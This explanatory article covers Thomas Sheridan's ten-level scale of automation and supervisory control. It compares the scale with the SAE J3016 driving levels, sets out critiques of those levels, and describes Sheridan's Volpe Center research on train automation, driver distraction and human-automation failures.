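# Thomas B. Sheridan's levels of automation and the levels of driving automation

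## What did Sheridan's scale measure?

A level of automation (LoA) is a point on a scale that describes how a person and a computer share a decision. Thomas B. Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the best-known scale, which has ten points, in a 1978 report on remote-controlled undersea machines. At LoA 1 the person does everything, and at LoA 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The levels between cover different ways of suggesting, approving, vetoing and reporting. Engineers have since applied the scale to aircraft, power plants, factories and robots. People who write about self-driving cars often call it the ancestor of the numbered levels that the US road safety agency NHTSA and the standards body SAE use for driving.

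Sheridan directed MIT's Human-Machine Systems Laboratory and studied how people work with machines that partly run themselves. In his *Fellow Profile* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), he counts models of supervisory control and of levels of automation among his main contributions. Supervisory control came first, and the scale is easier to understand with knowledge of the original problem.

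### Supervising a machine on the seabed

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, motors and often a mechanical arm, which a person controls from a distance. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use such machines on the ocean floor and on other planets, but giving the operator a good view of the work was hard and expensive, and signals took time to travel. An operator facing a long delay tends to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. William Ferrell, who worked with Sheridan at MIT, had found that people could still do the job this way, but it took longer as the delay grew.

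*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), from the same university, tested a way around the delay. The remote machine would make some simple decisions itself, so that the person could stop being an "operator" and become a "supervisor" who issues larger instructions. Participants used two knobs to move a pair of fingers on a screen, pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could also switch on three automatic routines, one to grip and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower and release the block.

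The results were mixed. Supervision had some advantages when the task was hard to do by hand, but it took more training, and the routines eased the strain of watching more than they saved time. Operators also tended to want a view of the automatic parts, to reassure themselves that the routines were doing what the operators had intended. That observation was anecdotal, but it's an early sign of a recurring problem in automation, which is that people still need to watch the work they hand over.

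When *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) appeared, computers were getting smaller and cheaper, and divers were reaching the limit of the depths at which they could work safely. Many undersea jobs differ each time, so a machine that repeats one fixed routine can't do them. No robot could do them entirely alone, and nobody knew how to build one that could. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank therefore suggested levels of automation, which would give some of the benefit of an autonomous machine without requiring one, and supervisory control, which would let a person assign tasks to machines and then monitor them.

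In an MIT system called SUPERMAN, for example, the person handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine did the well-defined parts, according to Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and entered a short program that made it grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

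Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined supervisory control in general terms. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, receive information from it and adjust it from time to time, while the computer runs the control loop, sensing its surroundings and acting on them without waiting for each command. Sheridan and Hennessy compared the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff, and found the same arrangement in power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems. They warned that supervisory control still depends on human decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them.

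In a list that HFES published, Sheridan breaks the supervisor's job into planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems and intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Most of this work is planning and monitoring, and very little of it is manual control.

### The ten levels

A supervisor can keep a lot of say over each action or almost none, and the scale is a way to describe how much.

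The wording that people usually quote comes from a shorter list in Sheridan's 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, rather than from the 1978 report. He and two co-authors reprinted the list in 2000. Johnson and colleagues describe the original table as three pages long, with separate columns for the person and the computer and arrows between them. It broke each decision into elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. The table below paraphrases the shorter list and uses most of those elements as columns.

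| LoA | What the computer does | Who finds options | Who selects | Who approves | Who acts | When the person hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person | Person | Person | Person | The person acts |
| 2 | Lays out the full set of options | Computer | Person | Person | Person | The person acts |
| 3 | Cuts the set down to a few | Computer | Person, from the shortlist | Person | Person | The person acts |
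| 4 | Recommends one option | Computer | Computer, but the person may choose otherwise | Person | Person | The person acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Computer | Computer | Person | Computer | Before the action |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | Computer | Computer | Nobody, but the person may veto | Computer | Before the action |
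| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Afterwards, always |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Afterwards, at the computer's choice |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Never, as a rule |

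Some of the rewording changed the substance. At LoA 6, the computer in the 1978 table informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but in the later list the person has only a "restricted time to veto". A warning half a second before the action would fit the second description but not the first, so these could be quite different machines. LoA 3 also varies. In the usual list, the computer discards most of the alternatives at this level. In Sheridan's version for air traffic control on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the computer ranks them instead, so the person can still pick the lowest-ranked option.

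The steps differ in size and in kind. From LoA 1 to LoA 4, the computer takes over more of the work of choosing an action, but the person still has to carry it out. At LoA 5, the computer carries out the action if the person approves. LoA 6 removes the need for approval, and LoA 7 removes the chance to veto. From then on, the person has no part in the decision, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out afterwards.

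Johnson and colleagues go further and doubt that the levels form a proper order. A computer that only gathers options may already have determined the decision if it filters them and the person has no other way to learn what they were, even though it looks less powerful than one that selects among them. This objection seems right and applies most clearly to LoA 3. The ten numbers are best read as labels for different arrangements that run only roughly from less to more computer control, so it makes no sense to say that LoA 8 is twice as automated as LoA 4.

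### Approval and veto

The most important break in the scale is between LoA 5 and LoA 6. At both levels the computer picks an action, tells the person and can carry it out. If the person does nothing, the computer waits at LoA 5 but goes ahead at LoA 6.

Consider a car that comes up behind a slow truck on a highway and works out that it should move into the left lane.

- **LoA 4:** The car displays a suggestion to change lanes. The driver checks the mirror and steers, or ignores the suggestion and stays put.
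- **LoA 5:** The car makes the same suggestion and offers to do the steering. It moves over only if the driver presses a button to agree.
- **LoA 6:** The car announces that it will change lanes in, say, five seconds. It moves over unless the driver presses a button to cancel.
- **LoA 7:** The car changes lanes and then displays a message that it has done so.

If a motorcycle is coming up on the left and the car's sensors have missed it, an attentive driver can prevent the accident at LoA 4, 5 or 6, though at LoA 6 the driver has only five seconds to notice the announcement, see the motorcycle and find the button. A driver looking at a phone is safe from this mistake at LoA 4 and 5, because the car stays in its lane, but at LoA 6 the car changes lanes anyway. At LoA 7 even an attentive driver can't veto the lane change beforehand. The driver might still grab the wheel halfway across, but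 the scale doesn't cover that.

Designers should probably stop at LoA 5 for an optional lane change, but they may need a higher level when doing nothing is dangerous. Some airliners have a system that detects a loss of cabin pressure, warns the crew and starts a countdown. If the crew neither cancels the warning nor takes control, the aircraft turns aside and descends by itself to breathable air. This is LoA 6. Requiring approval, as LoA 5 does, would defeat the system's purpose, because a crew short of oxygen may be unable to give it.

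However, a veto is useful only if the person is watching. Johnson and colleagues point out that LoA 6 assumes a person follows the computer's activity as it happens, and that it requires some way to stop the computer. Yet the elements of the 1978 table do not include "stop".

### Why one number can mislead

The scale measures who has authority over an action, not how capable the machine is. A thermostat that turns on a boiler and tells nobody belongs near the top of the scale, while a car that could drive across a continent unaided would be at LoA 5 if it asked for permission before each maneuver. The word "autonomy" tends to obscure this distinction. Johnson and colleagues observe that someone could describe a machine at LoA 6 as semi-autonomous, because six is near the middle of the scale, or as fully autonomous, because the machine can do the whole task. Someone could even say it has no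 autonomy if it acts only at a person's direction.

The title of the 1978 table also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". A lane change is one such step, and a drive to work involves thousands. One car might suggest a route at LoA 4, change lanes at LoA 5 and brake for a pedestrian at LoA 7 on the same trip, so the car as a whole has no single LoA. Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers gradually stretched the levels to cover all the activity of complex systems. They suspect this is why Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

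In 2000 Sheridan revised the scheme with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, psychologists who worked on attention and automation. They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function gets its own rating from low to high, so a system has four ratings instead of one.

TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, shows why this helps. It picks up signals from nearby aircraft, works out whether any is on a collision course, and tells the pilot aloud to climb or descend. The pilot then switches off the autopilot and flies the maneuver by hand. This is LoA 4 on the ten-point scale, because the computer recommends one action and the pilot carries it out or refuses. That sounds like modest automation, with a pilot who weighs advice.

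The four ratings look quite different. Acquiring and analyzing the information are both almost entirely automatic, and in cloud or at night the pilot may have no independent way to check either. Deciding is nominally at LoA 4, but airlines expect pilots to follow the advice unless they have a definite reason not to. Only the action is manual, and it puts a heavy burden on the pilot, who rarely gets to practice this kind of flying. A newer version passes the instruction to the autopilot, which flies the maneuver. The system then jumps to above LoA 6 on the single scale, as if the computer had taken over the whole job, but on the four ratings only the pilot's part in deciding and acting changes.

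Johnson and colleagues accept that the revision's four functions differ in important ways, but object that the model still leaves out how the person and the machine depend on each other while they work. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, another researcher in the field, that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a level from the scale to predict how well people will perform. It matters much less in the lane-change example, where the levels only specify what the car will do if the driver says yes, says no or says nothing.

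## Did the driving levels come from Sheridan's scale?

SAE's driving levels probably did not come directly from Sheridan's scale. The committee that wrote them has said its source was a German legal study. Sheridan's scale may be connected to them indirectly, because human factors researchers were numbering degrees of automation long before anyone did it for cars, but that is much harder to establish.

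### Three schemes become one

The first driving levels came from the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). In 2012 its expert group described five classes, from "driver only" to "full automation", as part of a study of the legal consequences of automated driving. An English version followed in 2013. In the top class, the system could detect that it was reaching its limits and bring the car to a safe state by itself, but no class covered a car that could drive anywhere.

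NHTSA's preliminary *Automated Vehicles Policy*, published in May 2013, says that people were struggling to tell the new technologies apart and that placing them on a "continuum of vehicle control automation" helped. The agency divided this continuum into five levels, numbered 0 to 4, mainly by how much of the safety-critical control the driver still performed.

SAE issued its own scheme, J3016, in January 2014. Bryant Walker Smith announced it in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* as a 12-page report built around six levels. Smith, a legal scholar, sat on the committee with experts from industry and government. SAE split NHTSA's top level in two, separating cars that need no driver within certain limits from cars that need no driver anywhere.

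The United States therefore had two numbering systems until 2016, when the Department of Transportation used SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to the trade magazine *Heavy Duty Trucking*, that made J3016 the de facto global standard. NHTSA has since used the levels in its own guidance, such as *Automated Driving Systems*, which offers voluntary safety advice for systems at SAE Levels 3 to 5.

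SAE has revised J3016 three times. The April 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs to 41 pages and is still in force in late 2026. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which was under review in September 2026. According to DIN, the German standards body, work on a successor began in August 2023.

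### What the six SAE levels mean

The definitions of the driving levels use the terms "dynamic driving task" and "operational design domain". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. It does not include choosing a destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which engineers designed a driving system to work.

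The fallback is what the person or the system does when the system fails or is about to leave its operational design domain. A person may resume driving. The system's message prompting the person to do so is called a request to intervene. If the trip can't continue, the aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state (such as a stop on the shoulder) that lowers the risk of a crash.

| SAE Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds to the road | Who handles the fallback | Where it works |
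|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
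| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

For the person in the driver's seat, the biggest change comes between SAE Level 2 and SAE Level 3. At SAE Level 2, the driver has to watch the road constantly because the system can't recognize or handle some events. At SAE Level 3, the person may stop watching but must respond to a request to intervene. In one of SAE's examples, a system driving in a freeway traffic jam comes upon a crash scene and prompts the person to take over and steer around the wreckage. At SAE Level 4, a car that suffers a serious fault would instead turn on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help.

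SAE levels apply to individual features, not whole cars. The same car might have cruise control at Level 1, a traffic jam system at Level 3 and automatic valet parking at Level 4. The feature also has to work on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count, because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

No test can establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns it based on the role it designed for the person. Someone who falls asleep while using an SAE Level 3 system still has, by definition, the role of the person ready to take over.

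### The evidence for a debt

The current edition of J3016 doesn't mention Sheridan in its text or reference list. The list includes the BASt study, a chapter by Smith on how engineers and lawyers talk about robots, and a 1985 chapter by the psychologist J. A. Michon, whom SAE credits with dividing driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. SAE was evidently willing to cite older research on human behavior when it used it, which makes Sheridan's absence slightly stronger evidence that the driving levels didn't come from his scale. It isn't proof, since people often absorb an idea without knowing where it came from.

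The drafters' account is stronger evidence. SAE International explains that its task force reviewed the BASt study, discussed it with BASt, and concluded that it fit the task force's principle of starting with what already exists and changing only what is necessary. The task force then "largely adopted the BASt levels", adding a sixth level, changing the names to match, and supplying definitions, explanations and examples. Smith's announcement doesn't mention a debt to Sheridan either.

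SAE's tenth-anniversary history supports the same conclusion. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) describe a document that began by supplying common technical terms and later expanded to recognize human roles. If the committee had started from a theory of how people supervise machines, human roles would probably have come first. The contrast may be overstated, though, because SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the 2014 edition, already stated the aim of clarifying the driver's role at each level.

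The remaining evidence is that both schemes use numbered steps that run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. This is weak evidence, because almost anyone who numbered degrees of automation would arrange them like that. A shared oddity would be more persuasive, but the schemes don't have one. For example, no SAE level depends on whether the driver has time to veto an action, as one of Sheridan's levels does.

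Sheridan may also have influenced the driving levels indirectly. In the late 1990s Kaber and Mica Endsley, another human factors researcher, developed a different ten-level model. They drew on earlier work, including Sheridan's, and meant their model to cover factories, remote-controlled machines, air traffic control and aircraft. Some accounts of the driving levels treat this model as an early example of the modern numbered format, and credit Sheridan only with describing the roles of people and machines in words. They give him too little credit, because his 1978 table was already numbered. Numbered levels were therefore familiar in human factors research before 2012, but this history doesn't show that anyone at BASt, NHTSA or SAE took the format from there, so Sheridan is a predecessor of the driving levels but not a documented source.

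### The same car on both scales

Sheridan's scale grades authority over a decision, while the SAE levels divide the driving task between human and system, including who watches the road and who takes over if the system can't continue. The table compares the two scales and places three familiar systems on both. The LoA figures are approximate, and each applies only to the action named.

| | Sheridan's scale | SAE J3016 |
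|---|---|---|
| What gets a level | One decision | One driving feature while it is switched on |
| What determines the level | Who proposes, approves and carries out the action, and when the person hears of it | Who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, who handles the fallback, and where the feature works |
| Lowest level | LoA 1: the computer gives no help | SAE Level 0: the driver performs the whole dynamic driving task |
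| Highest level | LoA 10: the computer decides and ignores the person | SAE Level 5: the system drives wherever a typical driver could |
| Adaptive cruise control slows for a car ahead | About LoA 7 | SAE Level 1 |
| A highway assistance system corrects its steering | About LoA 7 | SAE Level 2 |
| A robotaxi changes lanes | LoA 7 or higher | SAE Level 4 |

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front. When that car slows, the system slows the driver's car without the driver's approval, and the driver feels it happen. This is fairly high on Sheridan's scale but only one step from the bottom of SAE's, because the driver still has to steer and watch the road.

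The highway system adds steering, so it moves up an SAE Level, but it makes each small correction with the same authority as before. If it can also change lanes, the manufacturer could have it wait for the driver's consent (LoA 5) or act without it (LoA 7). That difference matters a great deal on Sheridan's scale, but the system stays at SAE Level 2 either way, as long as the driver has to supervise.

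The robotaxi normally changes lanes without consulting anyone, but SAE gives an example in which a vehicle at SAE Level 4 stops for an object that seems too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle has waited for a person's permission for that one decision, as at LoA 5, but it remains at SAE Level 4 because the assistant gives advice and never drives.

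In another of SAE's examples, the assistant gives the vehicle a new path around roadworks and the vehicle follows it. None of Sheridan's ten levels fits this well. The person chooses the action and the computer carries it out, but on the usual list the computer acts only at LoA 5 and above, where it has also chosen the action. The gap is awkward because giving a machine a task and letting it do the work is ordinary supervisory control.

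Other SAE distinctions have no counterpart on Sheridan's scale. Two cars could steer, brake and change lanes in the same way, with the same LoA for every action, while one was at SAE Level 3 and the other at SAE Level 4. Those two levels differ in who has to cope when something goes wrong. SAE Level 4 and SAE Level 5 differ only in where the system works.

SAE International acknowledges that this last step mixes the division of work with the conditions in which it applies in a single set of levels. A higher level therefore doesn't always need better technology. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at SAE Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

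### Sheridan's verdict

Sheridan himself has criticized the driving levels. In 2018 he commented on an article by Kaber in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Canellas and Haga (2020) report in *Unsafe At Any Level* that he explained that levels of automation were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He also gave NHTSA's categories, which by then were SAE's, as an example of levels that did not suit their context.

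Sheridan's doubts extended beyond cars. In another passage of the comment, quoted by EE World, he argued that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. If he is right, engineers cannot determine what to build from any set of levels, including his own.

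Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies automation in cars and aircraft, also believe that NHTSA, and SAE in its 2014 edition, confused levels of automation in general with levels of driving automation and used the two phrases interchangeably. SAE's summary of that edition does use both phrases, with "levels of driving automation" on one side and a reference to a table of "levels of automation for on-road vehicles" on the other. NHTSA still titles its public chart *Levels of Automation*. The shared name may be one reason people assume the driving levels descend from Sheridan's.

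### Do the levels do harm?

Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who have worked on human-automation interaction in aviation and military operations, think the driving levels are dangerous. They begin with the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because he wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that SAE Level 2 makes such accidents foreseeable, and a designer may be legally liable for foreseeable harm.

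Canellas and Haga argue that SAE Level 2 assigns the machine whatever it can do and leaves the rest to the driver. The driver must watch for rare failures and take over immediately when one occurs, but researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up this kind of monitoring for long. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone on a two-person team where only the teammate has the instructions. The teammate may stop without warning, and if the job then goes wrong, the person without the instructions gets all the blame. In their view, the levels should describe how the person and the machine will work together instead of who does what.

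Brad Templeton, in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, also blames the levels. Canellas and Haga find them too focused on the machine, but Templeton questions defining a robotic car by the human's role in driving it. He thinks the levels encouraged an attitude towards SAE Level 2 systems that played a small but real part in Tesla deaths. This is difficult to show, since a driver can trust a car too much without having heard of J3016. The evidence that people are poor monitors is much stronger than the evidence that a classification led anyone to build or misuse a particular car.

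SAE replies that its levels only describe driving automation. J3016 "is not a specification and imposes no requirements", and a feature isn't unsafe merely because it falls short of some level. SAE adds that the numbers are just labels, so SAE Level 4 is not "better" than SAE Level 2. This deals with the charge that SAE told manufacturers to leave drivers with an impossible job, because a company that builds a system at SAE Level 2 has made that choice itself.

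J3016's clause denying that its levels form a ladder is a weaker answer to the complaint that rising numbers make more automation look like progress. SAE wants J3016 to be useful for laws, technical requirements, the media and public debate, and its 2014 summary described "a step-wise progression through the levels". In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), an interviewee compares J3016 to a constitution for the field's definitions. Readers who see six numbered levels in a government chart will naturally take them for a ladder, and few will look up the clause.

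The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) proposes replacing the single scale with two dimensions, automation and human control, so that designers can aim for a high degree of both. A car could then do nearly all the steering and braking while the driver kept an easy and reliable way to override it.

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, kept Sheridan's single scale but argued against aiming for full automation at the top of it. Dizikes (2015) reports in *Should cars be fully driverless?* that Mindell pointed to Apollo, whose planners first expected to automate the moon missions fully. But the astronauts handled the landings, and the onboard computer helped make the spacecraft less automated and "closer to the perfect 5". Undersea vehicles likewise proved more effective with even a little communication with people, and airline pilots constantly correct small mistakes. Mindell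 concluded that cars wouldn't end up fully driverless, and predicted that Google's attempt to make them so would not be the most successful approach.

The examples are good evidence that people remain useful around advanced machines, but the scale adds little to them. Mindell gives a whole spacecraft one number, although Sheridan's levels apply to single decisions, and he treats 5 as the ideal middle. At LoA 5, the computer waits for approval before it acts, which would be dangerous when a car must brake for a child in the road. Google's project, now called Waymo, has since carried paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, which counts against the prediction. But Waymo employs people who advise its cars remotely when they get stuck, so Mindell was right that a person tends to remain somewhere in the network.

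## What did Sheridan do with the Volpe Center?

While he was an emeritus professor at MIT, Sheridan was a Senior Transportation Fellow at the John A. Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US Department of Transportation research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to the center's *Volpe Technical Experts*, he led or supported projects on human-automation interaction in aviation, driver distraction on highways, and rail safety.

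His interest in automated driving was much older. In 1970 he published an article in the journal *Human Factors* on the computer as driver, and in 1991 he wrote about intelligent highways. That year Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, and Sheridan later sat on a Transportation Research Board committee that reviewed the program.

### Automation in the cab of a high-speed train

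Sheridan also worked with Volpe from his laboratory at MIT. In the 1990s the Federal Railroad Administration funded MIT and Volpe to study what safety rules high-speed trains would need. At 300 km/h a train's driver has little time to read a signal and act on it. Automatic speed control might free the driver to look for faults, or it might leave the driver bored and slow to notice them.

In *Human Factors Phase III*, Multer, Lanzilotta and Sheridan (1998) compared three degrees of train automation. Under manual control, the driver worked the thrust and brakes with a lever. Under partial automation, cruise control held the speed the driver selected, and a second system stopped the train at the station once the driver switched it on. Under full automation, an autopilot followed preset speeds along the whole route and made the station stops, so the driver only had to watch for trouble.

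The simulator at Volpe had one screen for the view down the track at night and another for the instrument panel, with a modified boat throttle as the lever. The imaginary line ran 50 km between two stations. Twelve MIT students completed six hours of training and passed a driving test. Each then drove three three-hour sessions, one with each degree of automation, in an order that varied between students.

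Each participant faced 18 unexpected failures, six of each of three types. In a brake failure, the pressure on a gauge slowly dropped and the driver had to switch to another compressor. In a motor failure, a meter fell to zero and the driver had to cut the power and then reset a circuit breaker. In an obstruction, a car got stuck on a crossing and the driver had to brake hard. The table gives the average response time in seconds, with the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the times varied) in brackets.

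| Failure | Manual | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 22.8 (16.3) | 32.7 (30.4) | 22.0 (16.4) |
| Motor | 11.4 (15.1) | 20.1 (29.5) | 12.7 (10.6) |
| Obstruction | 4.1 (4.2) | 4.1 (3.5) | 5.1 (4.4) |

The partly automated train had the slowest average responses to brake and motor failures, and by far the most variable. Its responses to motor failures ranged from 2.6 seconds to just over two minutes. Multer and colleagues compared the groups' variances instead of their averages, because the usual test for averages assumes that the variances are equal. They used Bartlett's test, which gives a larger number the more the variances differ. The result was 12.5 for brake failures and 24.3 for motor failures, where anything above 9.21 is significant at the 1% level. For obstructions it was 1.1, and the average times did not differ significantly either.

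Multer and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the drivers were looking. A driver in manual control keeps checking the speedometer, so a fault on the same panel is easy to see. Cruise control removes that task, but the driver still has to look outside for the landmarks that show where to change speed. The autopilot removes both tasks, so the driver can watch the panel again.

This is plausible, but nobody recorded the participants' eye movements. If the drivers had spent more time looking outside, they should also have spotted the stuck cars sooner, and they didn't. Multer and colleagues suggest that everyone watched the crossings closely because a collision was serious and the crossings were in known places. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears, because a few extreme values can produce a significant result in Bartlett's test without a general difference in spread,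 and the analysis treated repeated responses from the same 12 people as independent.

The results do not support the idea that partial automation is a safe compromise. Multer and colleagues concluded that full automation would be useful on high-speed trains, but they worried that drivers would become complacent over months of work, which 15 hours per person could not reveal. Nine of the 12 participants felt least aware of the situation with the autopilot, yet six liked it best. Multer and colleagues did not think the problem with cruise control carried over to cars, because a car driver who looks at the road instead of the dashboard is looking where most of the danger is.

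### A phone call as a disturbance

In 2004 Sheridan published a paper in *Human Factors* that used control theory, the engineering of systems that correct themselves, to define driver distraction. A driver works in a loop, comparing the car's position and speed with the intended ones, correcting any difference, and checking the result. One loop keeps the car in its lane and another controls its speed. Sheridan treated distraction as a disturbance to either loop and sorted distractions by the part of the loop they disturb.

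Suppose the phone rings while a driver is following a van. The call could interfere at several points:

- **Intending:** The caller asks the driver to hurry, and the driver decides to go faster.
- **Sensing:** The driver looks down to see who is calling and misses the van's brake lights.
- **Deciding:** The driver sees the brake lights but is thinking about the conversation, and takes longer to choose a response.
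- **Acting:** The driver has one hand on the phone and turns the wheel too slowly.

The car responds to the driver's action, and the loop starts again. A hands-free phone removes most of the problems at the acting stage and some at the sensing stage. The conversation itself remains, which is why hands-free calls can still impair driving.

Sheridan modeled the switching of attention between road and device as sampled-data control, in which a controller gets measurements at intervals instead of continuously. Between glances at the road, the driver steers on old information. At 30 meters per second (about 67 mph), a car covers 60 meters during a two-second look at a phone. If it is also drifting sideways at 0.3 meters per second, it moves 0.6 meters off its line before the driver can correct it. Sheridan also considered how drivers anticipate the road ahead. A driver who has just seen a long,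 empty road can predict the next two seconds fairly well, but looking away for the same time at a busy junction is much riskier.

Parnell, Stanton and Plant (2016) list this model among the influential models of distraction, but add that none is universally accepted yet. The model is mainly useful for identifying which part of driving a device interferes with. A regulator can't use it to work out how many crashes each kind of interference causes, because that takes data.

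It is unclear whether the paper was Volpe work. Sheridan's highway work at the center was on driver distraction, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention Volpe or any project there. Volpe did have a wider connection with the subject, since it hosts *A Literature Review of Distraction Mitigation Strategies*, from a program that the car parts maker Delphi ran with General Motors, Ford and university researchers. Starting in 2003, the partners planned a car that would monitor the driver as well as the road and adjust its warnings and displays to the driver's state.

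### Learning from 38 failures

Sheridan's next major Volpe report was for NASA, which wanted lessons for a new air traffic system. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes 38 cases, although its abstract gives the number of accidents as 37. Twenty involve aircraft, six involve other vehicles, five involve industrial plants, and seven involve other systems, including a hospital scanner and a confusing ballot paper.

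They condensed the cases from accident investigations, research papers and books on design, and did not try to choose a representative sample. Some cases involve no accident, and in others automation played no part. They included the crash of a Concorde that ran over a metal strip, for example, because automated control towers might make people less likely to notice debris on a runway. The collection is therefore useful for understanding how failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

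Sheridan and Nadler assigned the causes to four groups: hardware and software design, procedures, management, and training. They found more than one type of cause in 29 of the 38 cases, and all four in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They admit that these assignments are a matter of judgment.

Sheridan and Nadler include no rail case, and their only road case is the iDrive dashboard in the 2003 BMW 7 Series. It had about 700 features, and *Road and Track* magazine complained that it made the driver think too much. Sheridan and Nadler call it a designer's "gadget fantasy gone wild". It's a good example of a device that could distract a driver, but they report no crash, and their evidence is scornful car reviews.

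The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* offers more lessons for automated driving. The ship's autopilot used GPS to stay on course. The antenna cable ran where sailors often walked, and it eventually frayed. Without a GPS signal, the system switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading, and stopped correcting for wind and tides. The only sign of the change was a small piece of text on a display. The officers kept trusting the map on their screen while the ship drifted miles off course and ran aground off Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

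In another case, the autopilot of an ATR-72 airliner counteracted the effect of ice on the wings without the crew's knowledge. When it reached its limit, it switched itself off, as designed. The aircraft rolled sharply and dived, and the surprised crew could not recover it. Unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who had time to take over but didn't know they needed to, the pilots knew at once and had almost no time to act.

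Sheridan and Nadler conclude that automation turns people into supervisors rather than removing them from a system. They describe an experiment in which air traffic controllers used a very reliable tool for predicting conflicts between aircraft. In one scenario the tool missed a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's plan to change course. Many controllers noticed it late or not at all, and eye tracking showed that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. The train study lacked this kind of evidence.

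They recommend preventing errors first through better design, then through training. They think warnings are probably the least effective safety measure, though possibly the best protection against lawsuits. This raises a concern about any car that relies on a warning to bring its driver back to the task of driving.

The review also includes a shortened version of Sheridan's scale, with eight levels instead of ten, and a caution that no level guarantees safety. Sheridan and Nadler recommend moving back toward manual control when something happens that the automation can't handle. But they also include another researcher's lesson that switching off automation in an emergency has led to disaster when the person's recovery was too slow or wrong. Leaving it on has also led to disaster. They don't explain how a designer should choose between the two.

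### When people should not be in charge

At a Volpe roundtable on April 13, 2012, Sheridan argued that people should not always be in charge, according to the Volpe Center's *Automation and the Human* (2012). He said they should not have control when they have no time to respond or don't know enough to manage the situation responsibly. He added that automation sometimes needs to monitor the person, for example to wake up someone who has fallen asleep.

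His argument about time depended on how much people differ. The Volpe Center's *Expert Panel Explores Implications of Human-Machine Interactions* (2012) reports that in an emergency most people act quickly, but some wait and watch first. A system that allows enough time for the average person will therefore fail the slowest. The train study had shown the same problem on a small scale, when some trained, alert participants took many times longer than others to deal with the same fault.

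Another speaker, Robert Sumwalt of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said that people are poor monitors of highly automated systems. He preferred designs in which the operator actively controls the vehicle and the machine steps in only when the operator goes beyond safe limits. Like Sheridan, he would let a machine overrule a person in some circumstances. But his design assumes that the person is already driving, so it offers little help when a car that has been driving itself suddenly needs someone to take over, which is the case Sheridan took up in 2018.

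### Did this work reach NHTSA?

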